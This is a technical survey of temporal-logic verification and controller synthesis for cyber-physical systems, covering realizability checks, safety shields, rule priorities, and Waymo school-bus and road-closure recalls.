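In continuous time, no procedure can decide in general whether a system always obeys an STL formula. Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* by assuming that signals stay constant between clock ticks and take only finitely many values. They can then translate the formula into LTL and use an ordinary model checker. In a model of the heart's electrical system, the checker took 66 seconds to confirm that the lower chambers always activate 180 to 240 milliseconds after the upper ones. In a model of a pedestrian crossing, it took 1.6 seconds to find that people could wait longer than the rule allowed. The results apply to values rounded to three decimal places.

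Satisfiability, or whether any signal at all can obey a set of rules, is decidable if time is discrete and every interval has an end. Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026), in *STLSat*, give an example with two rules for watering crops:

- At every time from 0 to 100, the flow must reach at least 50 litres a minute at some point in the following 10 to 40 time units.
- Whenever the flow is that high, it must drop below 5 within 10 time units and then stay there for another 30.

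The conflict is hard to spot by reading the rules. The first rule requires a high flow at least once in every 31 consecutive time steps, but the second forces a low flow at 31 consecutive steps, counting both ends, so they cannot both hold. Shortening the low period by one time unit would remove the conflict. STLSat found the conflict in well under a second and identified these two rules as the cause, excluding a third rule that capped the flow.

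Such tools can be wrong. Two members of the team had helped create an earlier one that skipped time steps to save computation, and they discovered that it could miss conflicts at the skipped steps. They proved their new method correct and formalized the proof in the proof assistant Lean with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The new method can still be slow. On a set of 31 aerospace requirements, two of STLSat's three solving methods ran out of time after two minutes, and the third took 38 seconds to find that the requirements were consistent, which does not guarantee that they are realizable.

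## Assumptions about the environment, and rules that no controller can satisfy

Reactive synthesis treats the environment as an opponent, and an opponent without limits can defeat almost any useful rule. The school bus rule, for example, needs the laws of motion as assumptions. A flight control system may be able to meet its deadlines only if fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. Engineers therefore usually write a specification in the form "assumptions → guarantees". A controller satisfies it if the guarantees hold in every run where the assumptions hold.

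An implication is also true whenever its first half is false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes. If a player is hurt by accident, the promise also no longer requires the coach to win.

### When an assumption fails

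Once the 101st plane arrives at the flight control system, the formula is true whatever happens next, so the controller may stop serving all planes, even those it could easily handle. In another example from Bloem and colleagues, a controller must grant two kinds of request as soon as they arrive but can never grant both at once, and the specification assumes that the two never arrive together. If they do so even once, the controller may ignore all later requests. A tool that looks for a small circuit may well produce such a controller. A better controller would ignore one of the two simultaneous requests and then carry on as before.

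The water tank shield had the same weakness, since any behaviour outside its model counted as a win for the system. Similarly, a version of the bus rule might assume that the car can always brake at 4 m/s². One icy road makes this false, and the formula then allows the car to pass every bus for the rest of the run. The stopping-distance guard is safer because it is part of the rule itself and excuses the car from only one stop. An engineer could replace the guard with an assumption that no bus turns on its signal when the car is too close to stop. The rule would still be realizable, but a single late signal would cancel the rule for the rest of the run.

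It is easy to write a wrong assumption. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a small robot whose designers assumed that turning would always clear its distance sensor, G(turning → X clear). They were satisfied when they inspected the synthesized controller, but the real forklift turned in a corner of the room, faced another wall and stopped. The designers corrected the assumption. When they added a guarantee that the robot would not drop its cargo between stations, the specification became unrealizable without a further assumption, which was too complicated for them to write in GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that allows faster synthesis.

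One remedy is to change what counts as a good run. Ordinary synthesis rejects only runs in which the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail, and treats all others as equally good. Error-resilient synthesis ranks a run higher if the guarantees hold, even when the assumptions do not:

| Run | Score in ordinary synthesis | Score in error-resilient synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 |
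| Assumptions fail, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees fail | 1 | 1 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees fail | 0 | 0 |

Bloem and colleagues survey several methods of this kind. One weakens the safety assumptions as far as possible before synthesis, so that fewer events can break them. Another builds a controller that tolerates up to *k* violations, as long as it then has enough time to recover before the next ones. A third takes a controller that a tool has already built and adds ways for it to recover.

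Sometimes a controller cannot meet its guarantees when an assumption fails, as when two requests arrive together and it can grant only one. Robust synthesis tries to limit the resulting violations. For safety properties, a tool can count the steps at which the assumptions fail and the steps at which the guarantees fail, and look for a controller that keeps guarantee failures low in proportion to assumption failures. One double request should then lead to one missed grant. This count does not work for liveness properties, because no single step shows that a liveness property has failed. Existing methods also optimize only for the worst case, so the controller may still perform worse than it could when the environment is more cooperative.

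### Making the assumption false

A controller can also cause the failure itself. Suppose it must grant every request at the next step. The specification assumes that requests keep coming forever, but also that after each request the environment waits for a grant before making another:

(GF request ∧ G(request → X(¬request W grant))) → G(request → X grant)

GF means "again and again". The controller can satisfy this formula by never granting anything. After the first request, the environment has to wait forever, so requests stop coming. This violates the first assumption, so the whole formula is true.

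Synthesis tools for GR(1) use a stricter reading of the implication, under which the controller must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the trick above, because the controller breaks its guarantee at the first missing grant, before the environment has broken any safety assumption. But the trick still works if the rule says only that every request must be granted eventually, because the controller then doesn't break its guarantee at any particular step.

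*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a controller, built by the existing tool slugs, that meets its specification by making the assumption about its environment false. Two robots share a maze with two rows and three columns. One must keep travelling between the lower right and upper left corners, and the other between the lower left and upper right. Walls force both to use the middle column. The tool builds a controller for the first robot, assuming that the second keeps visiting its own two corners. The robots could take turns, but the controller waits until the second robot has moved up, then sends the first robot to the lower left corner and keeps it there forever. The second robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the specification no longer requires the first robot to visit its own corners.

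To fix this, they also require the controller to leave the environment, at every point in a run, some way to do what the assumptions say it will keep doing. With this condition, their algorithm found the controller that takes turns. Like the standard algorithm, it takes computing time that grows with the square of the size of the game. An engineer could not have added the condition as another LTL formula, because the condition concerns what could still happen, and an LTL formula describes only what does happen in a single run.

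Earlier work that Bloem and colleagues discuss defines an "assumption-preserving" controller as one that never prevents the environment from meeting its assumptions. A "best-effort" controller may prevent this only if every other controller that achieves the guarantees would have had to do the same. An engineer can also run a simple test before synthesis by swapping the two players and checking whether the environment can meet its assumptions whatever the system does. If it can, no controller can make them false. The test is strict, and the maze fails it because a robot that refuses to move can always block the other.

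The condition that Majumdar and colleagues added protects only assumptions that something will keep happening, and other assumptions can be just as easy to break. Suppose the bus rule assumed that the vehicle behind always stays at least 10 metres away. The car could brake sharply, bring that vehicle within 10 metres, and then be free to drive past the bus. The stricter reading of the implication would also allow this, because the assumption fails before the guarantee does. Swapping the players would reveal the problem, since the driver behind cannot always keep the distance when the car in front brakes without warning.

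### How the choice of numbers decides the answer

A specification can also be unrealizable however the tool treats the assumptions. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* describes this as the usual situation with shields. Its main example has the same form as the earlier rule about two integers, with 2 in place of 10 and a strict comparison at the end:

G((x < 2 → X y > 1) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x))

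As in the earlier strict version, who wins depends on the theory. With integers, the environment wins by playing 1 and then 2, because the second y would have to lie strictly between 1 and 2. With real numbers, the system wins by always playing 1.5.

The right theory therefore depends on what the numbers represent. If y is the number of valves to open, a shield based on real numbers might output 1.5. If y is the setting of a motor that moves in steps of 0.5, a tool that assumes integers will reject a rule that the motor could satisfy.

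For integers, there are at least two ways to repair the rule. Rodríguez and Sánchez replace y < x with y ≤ x, after which the system wins by always playing 2. An engineer could also keep the strict comparison and assume that x is never 2, and the same strategy would win. The first repair weakens what the controller guarantees, while the second keeps the original guarantee only as long as the environment never sets x to 2.

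### Finding the environment's winning moves

An engineer who learns only that a rule is unrealizable still has to find out why. A tool can synthesize a complete winning strategy for the environment, but the resulting automaton may be too large to read. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* describes how to find a short play that defeats the system. The method "unrolls" the rule by writing a separate copy, with its own variables, for each of the first *k* steps. It then uses a solver to check whether the environment can force a violation within those steps.

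With the rule above and k = 1, the tool checks whether some x₁ makes every y₁ break the rule, counting any requirement about later steps as satisfied. No x₁ does, because the system can always pick a y₁ below x₁. With k = 2, the tool checks whether some x₁ and x₂ make every choice of y₁ and y₂ break the rule, and the solver returns x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Because the tool tries one step first, then two, and so on, the play it finds is always as short as possible.

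This play is an unconditional explanation, meaning that the environment can fix all its moves in advance. The system would lose even if it knew them beforehand. In a conditional explanation, the environment's later moves depend on the system's answers. The following integer rule has explanations of both kinds:

- If x is below 5, y must be above 9 three steps later.
- If x is from 5 to 9, the next y must be above 9 if the current y is negative, and at most 9 otherwise.
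- If x is from 10 to 15, the current y must be less than x.
- If x is above 15, the current y must be greater than x.

The shortest unconditional explanation takes four steps. The environment plays a number below 5 at the first step and 10 at the fourth, when y must be both above 9 and below 10. The conditional explanation takes two steps. The environment plays 7 first, and its second move depends on the controller's answer, y. If y was negative, the environment plays 10, and the next y must again be above 9 and below 10. If y was zero or more, it plays 18, and the next y must be at most 9 and greater than 18. Without the first line of the rule, no unconditional explanation would exist.

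Both searches are sound, so any play they find proves that the rule is unrealizable. The unconditional search is incomplete, because some unrealizable rules can be defeated only by an environment that reacts to the controller. The conditional search is complete for safety properties, so it will expose any unrealizable rule given enough steps, but nobody knows in advance how many steps are enough. If it finds nothing in 20 steps, that shows only that the environment cannot force a violation within 20 steps.

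The team compared two ways of solving the queries given to the solver. One works directly with numbers, but the solver may never stop. The other uses Boolean abstraction to turn each query into one about true-or-false variables, solves it, and translates the answer back into numbers. With this method, the solver is certain to finish each query. The tests used eight industrial specifications, each in two versions, one where the environment had a winning play and one where it did not.

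| Search | With Boolean abstraction | Directly with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, 100 steps | 8 to 14 seconds, plus 3 to 7 for the abstraction | 11 to 19 seconds |
| Conditional, 10 steps | finished for all 16 versions | finished for 11 |
| Conditional, 20 steps | finished for 8 | finished for 3 |

For unconditional explanations, the two methods take about the same total time at 100 steps, including the time for abstraction. Conditional explanations take much longer to find. Even with Boolean abstraction, a 10-step search took 6 to 10 minutes for 13 of the 16 versions and about an hour or more for the other three. This limits their use, because industrial rules often need many steps. If one requirement refers to 0.2 seconds and another to 20 seconds, the tool needs 100 steps to cover both, and 10 steps cover only 2 seconds.

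Once an engineer has found an explanation, they need to check whether it describes something that could really happen. The team illustrates this with a simulated drone that has to avoid four circular zones in changing wind. According to the extended version of the paper, the wind can move the drone by up to 0.6 units per step along each axis, while the drone's own effort moves it by at most 0.5. So even when the drone resists at full power, the wind can push it 0.1 units in a chosen direction at every step. An unconditional explanation might show that the wind is too strong, while a conditional one might show that the wind makes the drone fail only by reversing direction from one step to the next, which real wind is unlikely to do.

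In either case, the engineer can add an assumption that limits the wind, but the guarantee then depends on that limit. To make the plays more realistic, the team suggests asking the solver for moves that change as little as possible between steps, so it would pick x = 1 followed by x = 2 over x = 0 followed by x = 2. They leave open whether a longer unconditional explanation is better than a shorter conditional one. They measured how fast the tool finds explanations, but not whether the explanations help engineers repair their rules.

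### Checking that a robot always has a safe action

Kim and colleagues applied a realizability check to a shield for a simulated robot that had to reach a target in an unfamiliar room. The starting point, the target and the rectangular obstacles changed every time. The robot had no map, but it knew its own position and direction and the target's position. Its lidar sensor used laser beams to measure distances in 23 directions. At each step the robot turned and then moved forwards or backwards, by amounts that its neural network chose.

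The collision rules follow this order. The robot may not turn right if any of the 23 distances is below its beam's threshold. The team calculated each threshold from the largest possible turn. A similar rule covers left turns. When moving forwards, the robot must travel less than the distance from the sensor to the nearest obstacle in its path, minus the distance its front extends beyond the sensor. If the obstacle is 30 centimetres from the sensor and the robot's front extends 10 centimetres beyond the sensor, the robot must move less than 20 centimetres.

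These rules can leave the robot moving back and forth in front of an obstacle until time runs out, so the team added a rule against repeating the same action in the same place. The shield stores recent positions and actions. Because real numbers rarely repeat exactly, it divides both into cells and forbids an action if the same combination of cells is already stored. The team could check this rule in advance because the robot's position and action determine its next position, as the anticipation fragment requires.

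This rule can conflict with the collision rules. In a tight corner, the only safe moves may be very small ones that all fall into the same cell, so after the robot has tried one of them, the shield has no permitted action left. To see how often this happened, the team ran 500 episodes for each of nine configurations without checking realizability first. The table gives the number of episodes in which the shield ran out of permitted actions.

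| Stored steps | Action grid of 3 | Action grid of 5 | Action grid of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With 100 stored steps and an action grid of 30, the shield never ran out of safe actions in testing, but the realizability check showed that it could. An event that occurs in 0.6% of episodes has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 500 episodes. If the team had relied on testing alone, it could have deployed a shield that occasionally had no safe action available.

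The check can also be too cautious. It allows any combination of lidar readings and stored history, including ones that could never occur in a real room, so it may reject a shield because of a situation the robot cannot reach. In this respect, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure, because it covers every situation in the model.

For the main experiment, the team used a configuration that had passed. The paper describes it as 30 stored steps and an action grid of 13, but that is not one of the nine configurations in the table, so the two numbers are probably swapped. The team tested five agents, with 100 runs for each of five random seeds. Two agents were fully trained experts, two came from an earlier stage of training, and the "unsafe" agent was the first expert without its lidar data. The shield could still use the lidar. In the table, each cell gives the percentage of runs that reached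 the target, then the percentage that ended in a collision.

| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with the closest safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Moderate A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Moderate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Unsafe | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

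For the four agents with lidar, the shield prevented the few collisions without clearly lowering their success rates. Those rates rose by two to five percentage points with the full shield, but they varied by about as much between seeds, so the improvement may be partly chance.

The agent without lidar is a harder test because its own choices are often dangerous. Without a shield, it collided in 78% of runs. The collision rules reduced this to 0%, but the robot reached its target in only 40% of runs and got stuck until time ran out in the rest. The rule against repetition raised the success rate to 47%. Choosing the safe turn closest to the one the agent proposed raised it to 69%, a much larger gain than for the other agents. The shield overrides this agent often, so the shield's choice of safe action matters more.

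After the team added the loop rule, the same agent collided in about 1% of runs. According to Kim and colleagues, the collisions happened because the robot could not see everything around it, and more lidar beams would prevent them. If the 23 beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 27 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre, so the corner of an obstacle can fit between them. The loop rule probably exposed the problem by making the robot explore instead of staying where it was. The realizability check could not have found the problem, because it guarantees only that some action satisfies the formula. The formula refers to lidar readings, so it prevents collisions only if the beams detect every obstacle.

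A second experiment did not need this assumption. Four simulated agents had to cross to opposite sides of an open area while keeping a minimum distance from each other, and the shield knew all their positions. Without the shield, 34% to 47% of runs ended in a collision. With it, none did, and the success rate rose from 53–66% to 93–97%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the team had not trained the agents to avoid each other and a single collision ended the run. Still, the absence of collisions matches the theory, which predicts none when the shield has complete information and an exact model of how the agents move.

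## Conflicting rules, exceptions and priorities

Traffic rules can conflict, as the simulated robot's collision and loop rules did. If a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, a car must either cross the lane boundary or wait behind the vehicle. To specify what the car should do, engineers have to distinguish exceptions, conflicts and priorities, which are easy to confuse.

Two simplified rules show the difference. Let *hold* be true while the car waits at a stopped school bus whose signal is on. Let *impeding* be true while the car is in the way of a vehicle that should have priority, such as a public bus. At each step the car either goes or waits.

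Stay: G(hold → ¬go)

Clear: G(impeding → go)

- An exception is a circumstance in which a rule does not apply. Texas drivers need not stop for a bus on a separate roadway, so Stay becomes G((hold ∧ ¬otherRoadway) → ¬go). A car that drives on in that case breaks no rule.
- A conflict is a situation in which two rules apply and no action satisfies both. Here that happens whenever hold ∧ impeding is true, so any run that satisfies F(hold ∧ impeding) breaks Stay or Clear. The environment can bring about such a run, which makes the pair unrealizable.
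- A priority determines which rule gives way. If Stay comes first, the pair becomes G(hold → ¬go) ∧ G((impeding ∧ ¬hold) → go).

The last formula looks like an exception to Clear, and LTL has no way to mark whether a formula states an exception or a priority. Under an exception, the waiting car has done nothing wrong, whereas under a priority it has broken Clear and should have broken it as little as possible. Suppose the car can stop for the school bus either across the exit of a side street, where it will block a public bus, or a few metres earlier. The formula allows both, because *hold* switches Clear off once the car is waiting. If the car may break Clear only when necessary, it has to stop earlier. But whether breaking Clear is necessary depends on what else the car could have done, which LTL cannot express.

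### Recall 25E084

In autumn 2025, a conflict like this one led Waymo robotaxis to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo explained the fault in a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The two requirements involved resemble Stay and Clear, although Waymo does not describe its software in terms of temporal logic.

Waymo designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In some cases, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus determined that it might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm.

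The features for keeping out of the way existed before the fault, which appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025. That release reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified the car as being in the way at a school bus. In the formulas, *impeding* became true in situations where it had been false, and two sensible requirements began to conflict.

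The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

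According to Waymo's filing, the remedy was a software update that no longer puts moving out of another vehicle's way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus, along with other, unspecified improvements around school buses. With Stay ranked first, an error in predicting *impeding* cannot set the car moving, so the remedy should also protect against future errors of this kind. It does not help if *hold* is mistaken, for example because the car has not recognized the bus's signal.

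Tests of the earlier software could easily have missed this problem, because the faulty behaviour did not appear before the August release. As with the robot's shield, a realizability check on the written rules would find the conflict even if testing never triggered it.

### The regulator's second look

NHTSA had opened its first evaluation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October 2025 after media reports. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the Austin school district then told the agency about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in such situations.

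On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents identified in its first evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

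Both statements can be true. An incident does not always lead to a citation, and the first known case in September 2025 did not. The query also does not establish that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, so most incidents could have happened after the update even if they had become less frequent. NHTSA keeps the total number confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

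The later incidents may also have other causes. In one Austin case, a car that had stopped behind a school bus drove past it after getting help from a human operator, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

### Weights

Rules can conflict when, for example, a car stops for a school bus and blocks the exit of a side street where a public bus is waiting to pull out. The simplest way to let one rule yield to another is to make them soft constraints. For each rule, an engineer chooses a weight and a measure of how badly a plan breaks the rule, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest weighted total.

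| Plan | Metres driven while the signal is on | Seconds spent blocking the public bus |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 |
| Drive past the school bus | 30 | 0 |

If the penalty is 1 per metre and 1 per second, the total is 40 for waiting and 30 for driving past, so the car breaks the law. If the penalty is 20 per metre, the total for driving past is 600 and the car waits. But the car will still drive past if the expected wait is longer than 600 seconds (ten minutes). Raising the penalty to 100 per metre extends this to 50 minutes. The law sets no time limit, so no fixed penalty per metre is high enough for every case.

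*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* adds that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret. Weighted sums also rule out some compromises. Suppose a third plan is to drive 10 metres and block the public bus for 30 seconds. It beats waiting only if a metre has less weight than a second, and it beats driving past only if a metre has more than one and a half times the weight of a second, so no choice of weights selects it. Nobody would want that compromise at a school bus, but it might be the best plan if two minor rules conflicted.

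### Lexicographic planning

A lexicographic order compares plans by the most important rule, and uses the next rule only if the plans tie. If Stay ranks above Clear, waiting is better than driving past, however long the public bus has to wait.

The usual way to find the best plan is to solve one optimization problem per rule. The program first minimizes the violation of the top rule, then minimizes the violation of the next rule without increasing the first, and so on down the list. Each rule adds another problem with more constraints, so this method becomes slow as the list grows.

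Halder and colleagues reduce the ranking to a single number. They sort the violations of each rule into a few levels, where level 0 means no violation. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the car's priorities are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in its lane, in that order. Collision has levels 0 and 1, progress 0 to 6, and lane 0 to 3. Writing the levels in binary, with one bit for collision, three for progress and two for lane, and joining the bits in that order gives a total of 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

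| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtake without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Overtake, get farthest, without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

This weighted sum always preserves the ranking. Progress and lane together can add at most 27, which is less than the 32 that a collision adds. The weights work because every violation now has a highest level. At the school bus, the highest level for Clear could be "blocking for more than 30 seconds", in which case blocking for an hour would count the same as blocking for a minute.

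The levels also stop trivial differences from deciding which plan wins. In a strict lexicographic comparison, a plan with violations of 3.005 and 100 beats one with 3.006 and 2, because 3.005 is slightly smaller than 3.006. With levels, those two numbers usually count as equal, so the second plan wins. But the planner can then worsen a violation of a higher rule to satisfy a lower one. Suppose level 1 of Stay covers any distance up to 5 metres, and a car on an icy road cannot avoid sliding 1 metre while the signal is on. The planner may let it roll the full 5 metres to clear the side street. A car that can obey Stay completely will still do so, because full compliance has its own level, level 0.

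Ordinary robustness does not account for how long a violation lasts, so a car that rolls at 2 m/s for one second gets the same score as one that does so for 15 seconds and passes the bus. Halder and colleagues therefore combine the size of a violation with its duration. An engineer still has to choose a weight for this combination, but the weight applies only within a rule, so it cannot change the ranking of the rules.

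This fallback is meant only for cases where attempts to repair an ordinary plan have also failed. Because the car would then break a rule deliberately, the paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated check approve the plan first. Without approval, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre that at least avoids collisions. The paper concludes from numerical experiments that the method scales well, but the method searches by sampling candidate plans, and such methods generally don't guarantee a solution within a fixed time.

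### Rulebooks

A lexicographic order requires engineers to rank every pair of rules, even pairs that nobody knows how to rank. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a more flexible method, called rulebooks, that they used on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of rules, each with its own measure of violation, and a ranking that may be incomplete. One rule may rank above another, or two rules may be equally important or incomparable (*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, 2021).

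One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly than the other, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If Stay ranks above Clear, waiting at the school bus is better than driving past, because waiting does worse on Clear but better on Stay.

If the rulebook leaves Stay and Clear incomparable, neither plan is better than the other. The planner still has to choose one, which Halder and colleagues consider a weakness of rulebooks. But the missing decision is easy to find, because engineers can list all incomparable pairs and check which of them can conflict. They can then settle those before the car drives. Censi and colleagues work out which changes to a rulebook preserve the constraints already in it. Ranking Stay above Clear is one such change, because it only decides between runs that were incomparable before.

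Rulebooks and lexicographic orders both rank whole rules, so a broad rule can be hard to rank. Clear, for example, covers every priority vehicle. If engineers want the car to keep a public bus waiting but make way for an ambulance, they have to split Clear into two rules and rank Stay between them.

### Defeasible rules

Laws often state what normally holds but allow for exceptions and stronger rules. Defeasible logics, which Donald Nute and others have developed since the 1980s, are designed for reasoning with such laws. In the notation below, ⇒ means "normally implies", and the last line ranks the first rule above the second.

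r1: hold ⇒ wait

r2: impeding ⇒ go

r1 > r2

If both conditions are true, the car should wait. Without the last line, the two rules would block each other, so neither conclusion would follow and a controller would have no instruction. An exception is written differently, as a defeater. The defeater "otherRoadway" can block the conclusion of r1 without supporting one of its own, so the car no longer has to wait but does not have to go either. This separates exceptions from priorities, which LTL does not do. It also suits legislation, because a new exception can be added as a new line without changing the old rules.

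In their basic form, these logics only derive what follows from the facts at one moment. They do not support planning ahead, so they would not yield an instruction to stop before the side street, and they do not model the environment as an opponent. To use such rules in a synthesis tool, an engineer can translate them into LTL by adding to each rule the condition that no stronger, conflicting rule applies. For r2 this gives G((impeding ∧ ¬hold) → go), the earlier priority formula. This is manageable for two rules, but Halder and colleagues call listing every combination of rules that might conflict cumbersome and often intractable.

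### Guarantees when rules may give way

A lexicographic planner breaks a rule only when it has to, provided that it finds the true minimum and its measures penalize only real violations. A plan that breaks no rule scores zero on every measure, and no other plan can score lower. But as with other planners, this holds only for the next few seconds of predicted traffic, so a plan that breaks no rule in that time can still bring the car too close to a school bus that is about to turn on its signal.

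Reactive synthesis can cover every behaviour of the environment in its model if the most important rules remain strict. An engineer can go down the ranking, adding one rule at a time and checking whether the set is still realizable. In the simplified example, Stay is realizable on its own but not together with Clear. Once the engineer limits Clear to steps where *hold* is false, the two are realizable together. The tool can then guarantee that the car always obeys Stay, and that it obeys Clear whenever it is not waiting for a school bus. A shield built from these formulas would replace "go" with "wait" whenever *hold* is true, whatever a prediction model predicts about other vehicles.

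How the engineer weakens the failing rule matters. Removing Clear would also make the set realizable, but the controller could then block public buses all day, even with no school bus nearby.

Asking the tool to break Clear as little as possible has the same drawback as robust synthesis, which considers only the worst case. Suppose a school bus might stop just after the car has pulled up across a side street, and the bus's lights might never go off. If no controller can rule this out, every controller that obeys Stay may block the exit forever. They all get the same worst-case score, so the score doesn't favor one that keeps side streets clear on ordinary days.

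## What the terms in a formula refer to

A shield for the school bus rule gets the value of the atom *signal* from other parts of the system, such as cameras, neural networks and sometimes people. If they report that the signal is off while the lights are flashing, the shield can enforce the formula correctly and still let the car drive past the bus.

Such errors have different causes. The system may misjudge a fact it could have established, or its sensors may be unable to observe the fact at all. The meaning of a term may also be unsettled, in which case better sensors would not help.

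### A wrong answer in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) is a preliminary account of one incident, on 12 January 2026.

At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed the bus, the worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car and the car behind it then drove past the extended stop arms, and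 there was no crash.

Only a left-turn lane separates the two directions of this street, so the law required oncoming cars to stop. But a shield built from the formulas for the bus rule would have let the Waymo car go. The answer "No" sets *signal* to false, which makes *released* true, so the Remain formula allows the car to move. The Stop formula does not apply because *duty* requires *signal*. A proof that the shield enforces both formulas would still be correct. Ranking the rules differently, as in the remedy for recall 25E084, would not help.

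The question to the worker combined two atoms, so "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The NTSB account does not explain why the worker gave that answer. Asking about each atom separately would at least show which one was wrong. An engineer could also let a remote answer turn *signal* on by itself, but turn it off only if the cameras agree. The car would then sometimes wait unnecessarily at a bus with its lights off, until somebody checked again.

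### Facts that the sensors cannot settle

An earlier incident in Atlanta shows a different problem. According to NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013*, a Waymo car went around a stopped school bus, driving near students who were getting off and then past the extended stop arm. The trade site EVMagz reports Waymo's explanation that the bus partly blocked the car's path and that the car's sensors could not detect the lights or the stop sign.

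If a program sets *signal* to true only when it detects flashing lights, it treats a hidden signal as one that is off. The simulated robot had a similar weakness with obstacles between its lidar beams. One remedy is to replace *signal* with an atom *maybeOn*, which is false only if the system has good evidence that the signal is off. A car that cannot see the lights of a stopped school bus then has to wait until it can see them, the bus moves, or the bus driver waves it on. But the car could wait all day beside a parked bus, so it also needs a way to get help, which may again mean asking a remote worker.

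An atom that expresses uncertainty is useful only if the rule attached to it is strict enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains Waymo's account of a car that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that was "potentially untraversable", slowed down and drove on. The water was in fact impossible to cross. The car should have stopped when it detected that the water might be untraversable.

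Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. In synthesis terms, this makes an assumption about the environment more likely to hold, so the controller depends less on judging the water correctly.

### What counts as a closed road

"Never enter a closed road" can be written as a formula with one atom for entering and one for *closed*, but *closed* is hard to define because closures take many forms. Waymo's cars drove into several kinds of closure in 2026.

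NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and, by 29 June, had updated all those capable of driverless operation. On 5 November, three cars entered another construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). That month, a car also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were forming a blockade on Interstate 280.

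An engineer could define *closed* by any of the things that marked these closures, but each definition leaves something out:

| *Closed* means | What the definition misses |
|---|---|
| There is a closure sign at the ramp | A lane that closes further along the freeway |
| Cones separate the lane from traffic | A ramp closed only by a sign |
| Police vehicles are blocking the road | Construction sites without police |
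| An authority has announced a closed zone | Any closure that nobody has announced |

Combining all four with "or" covers more cases but introduces new ambiguities. For example, a police car parked on the shoulder may or may not be part of a blockade, and a gap between cones may be an entrance for construction vehicles or a place where a cone fell over.

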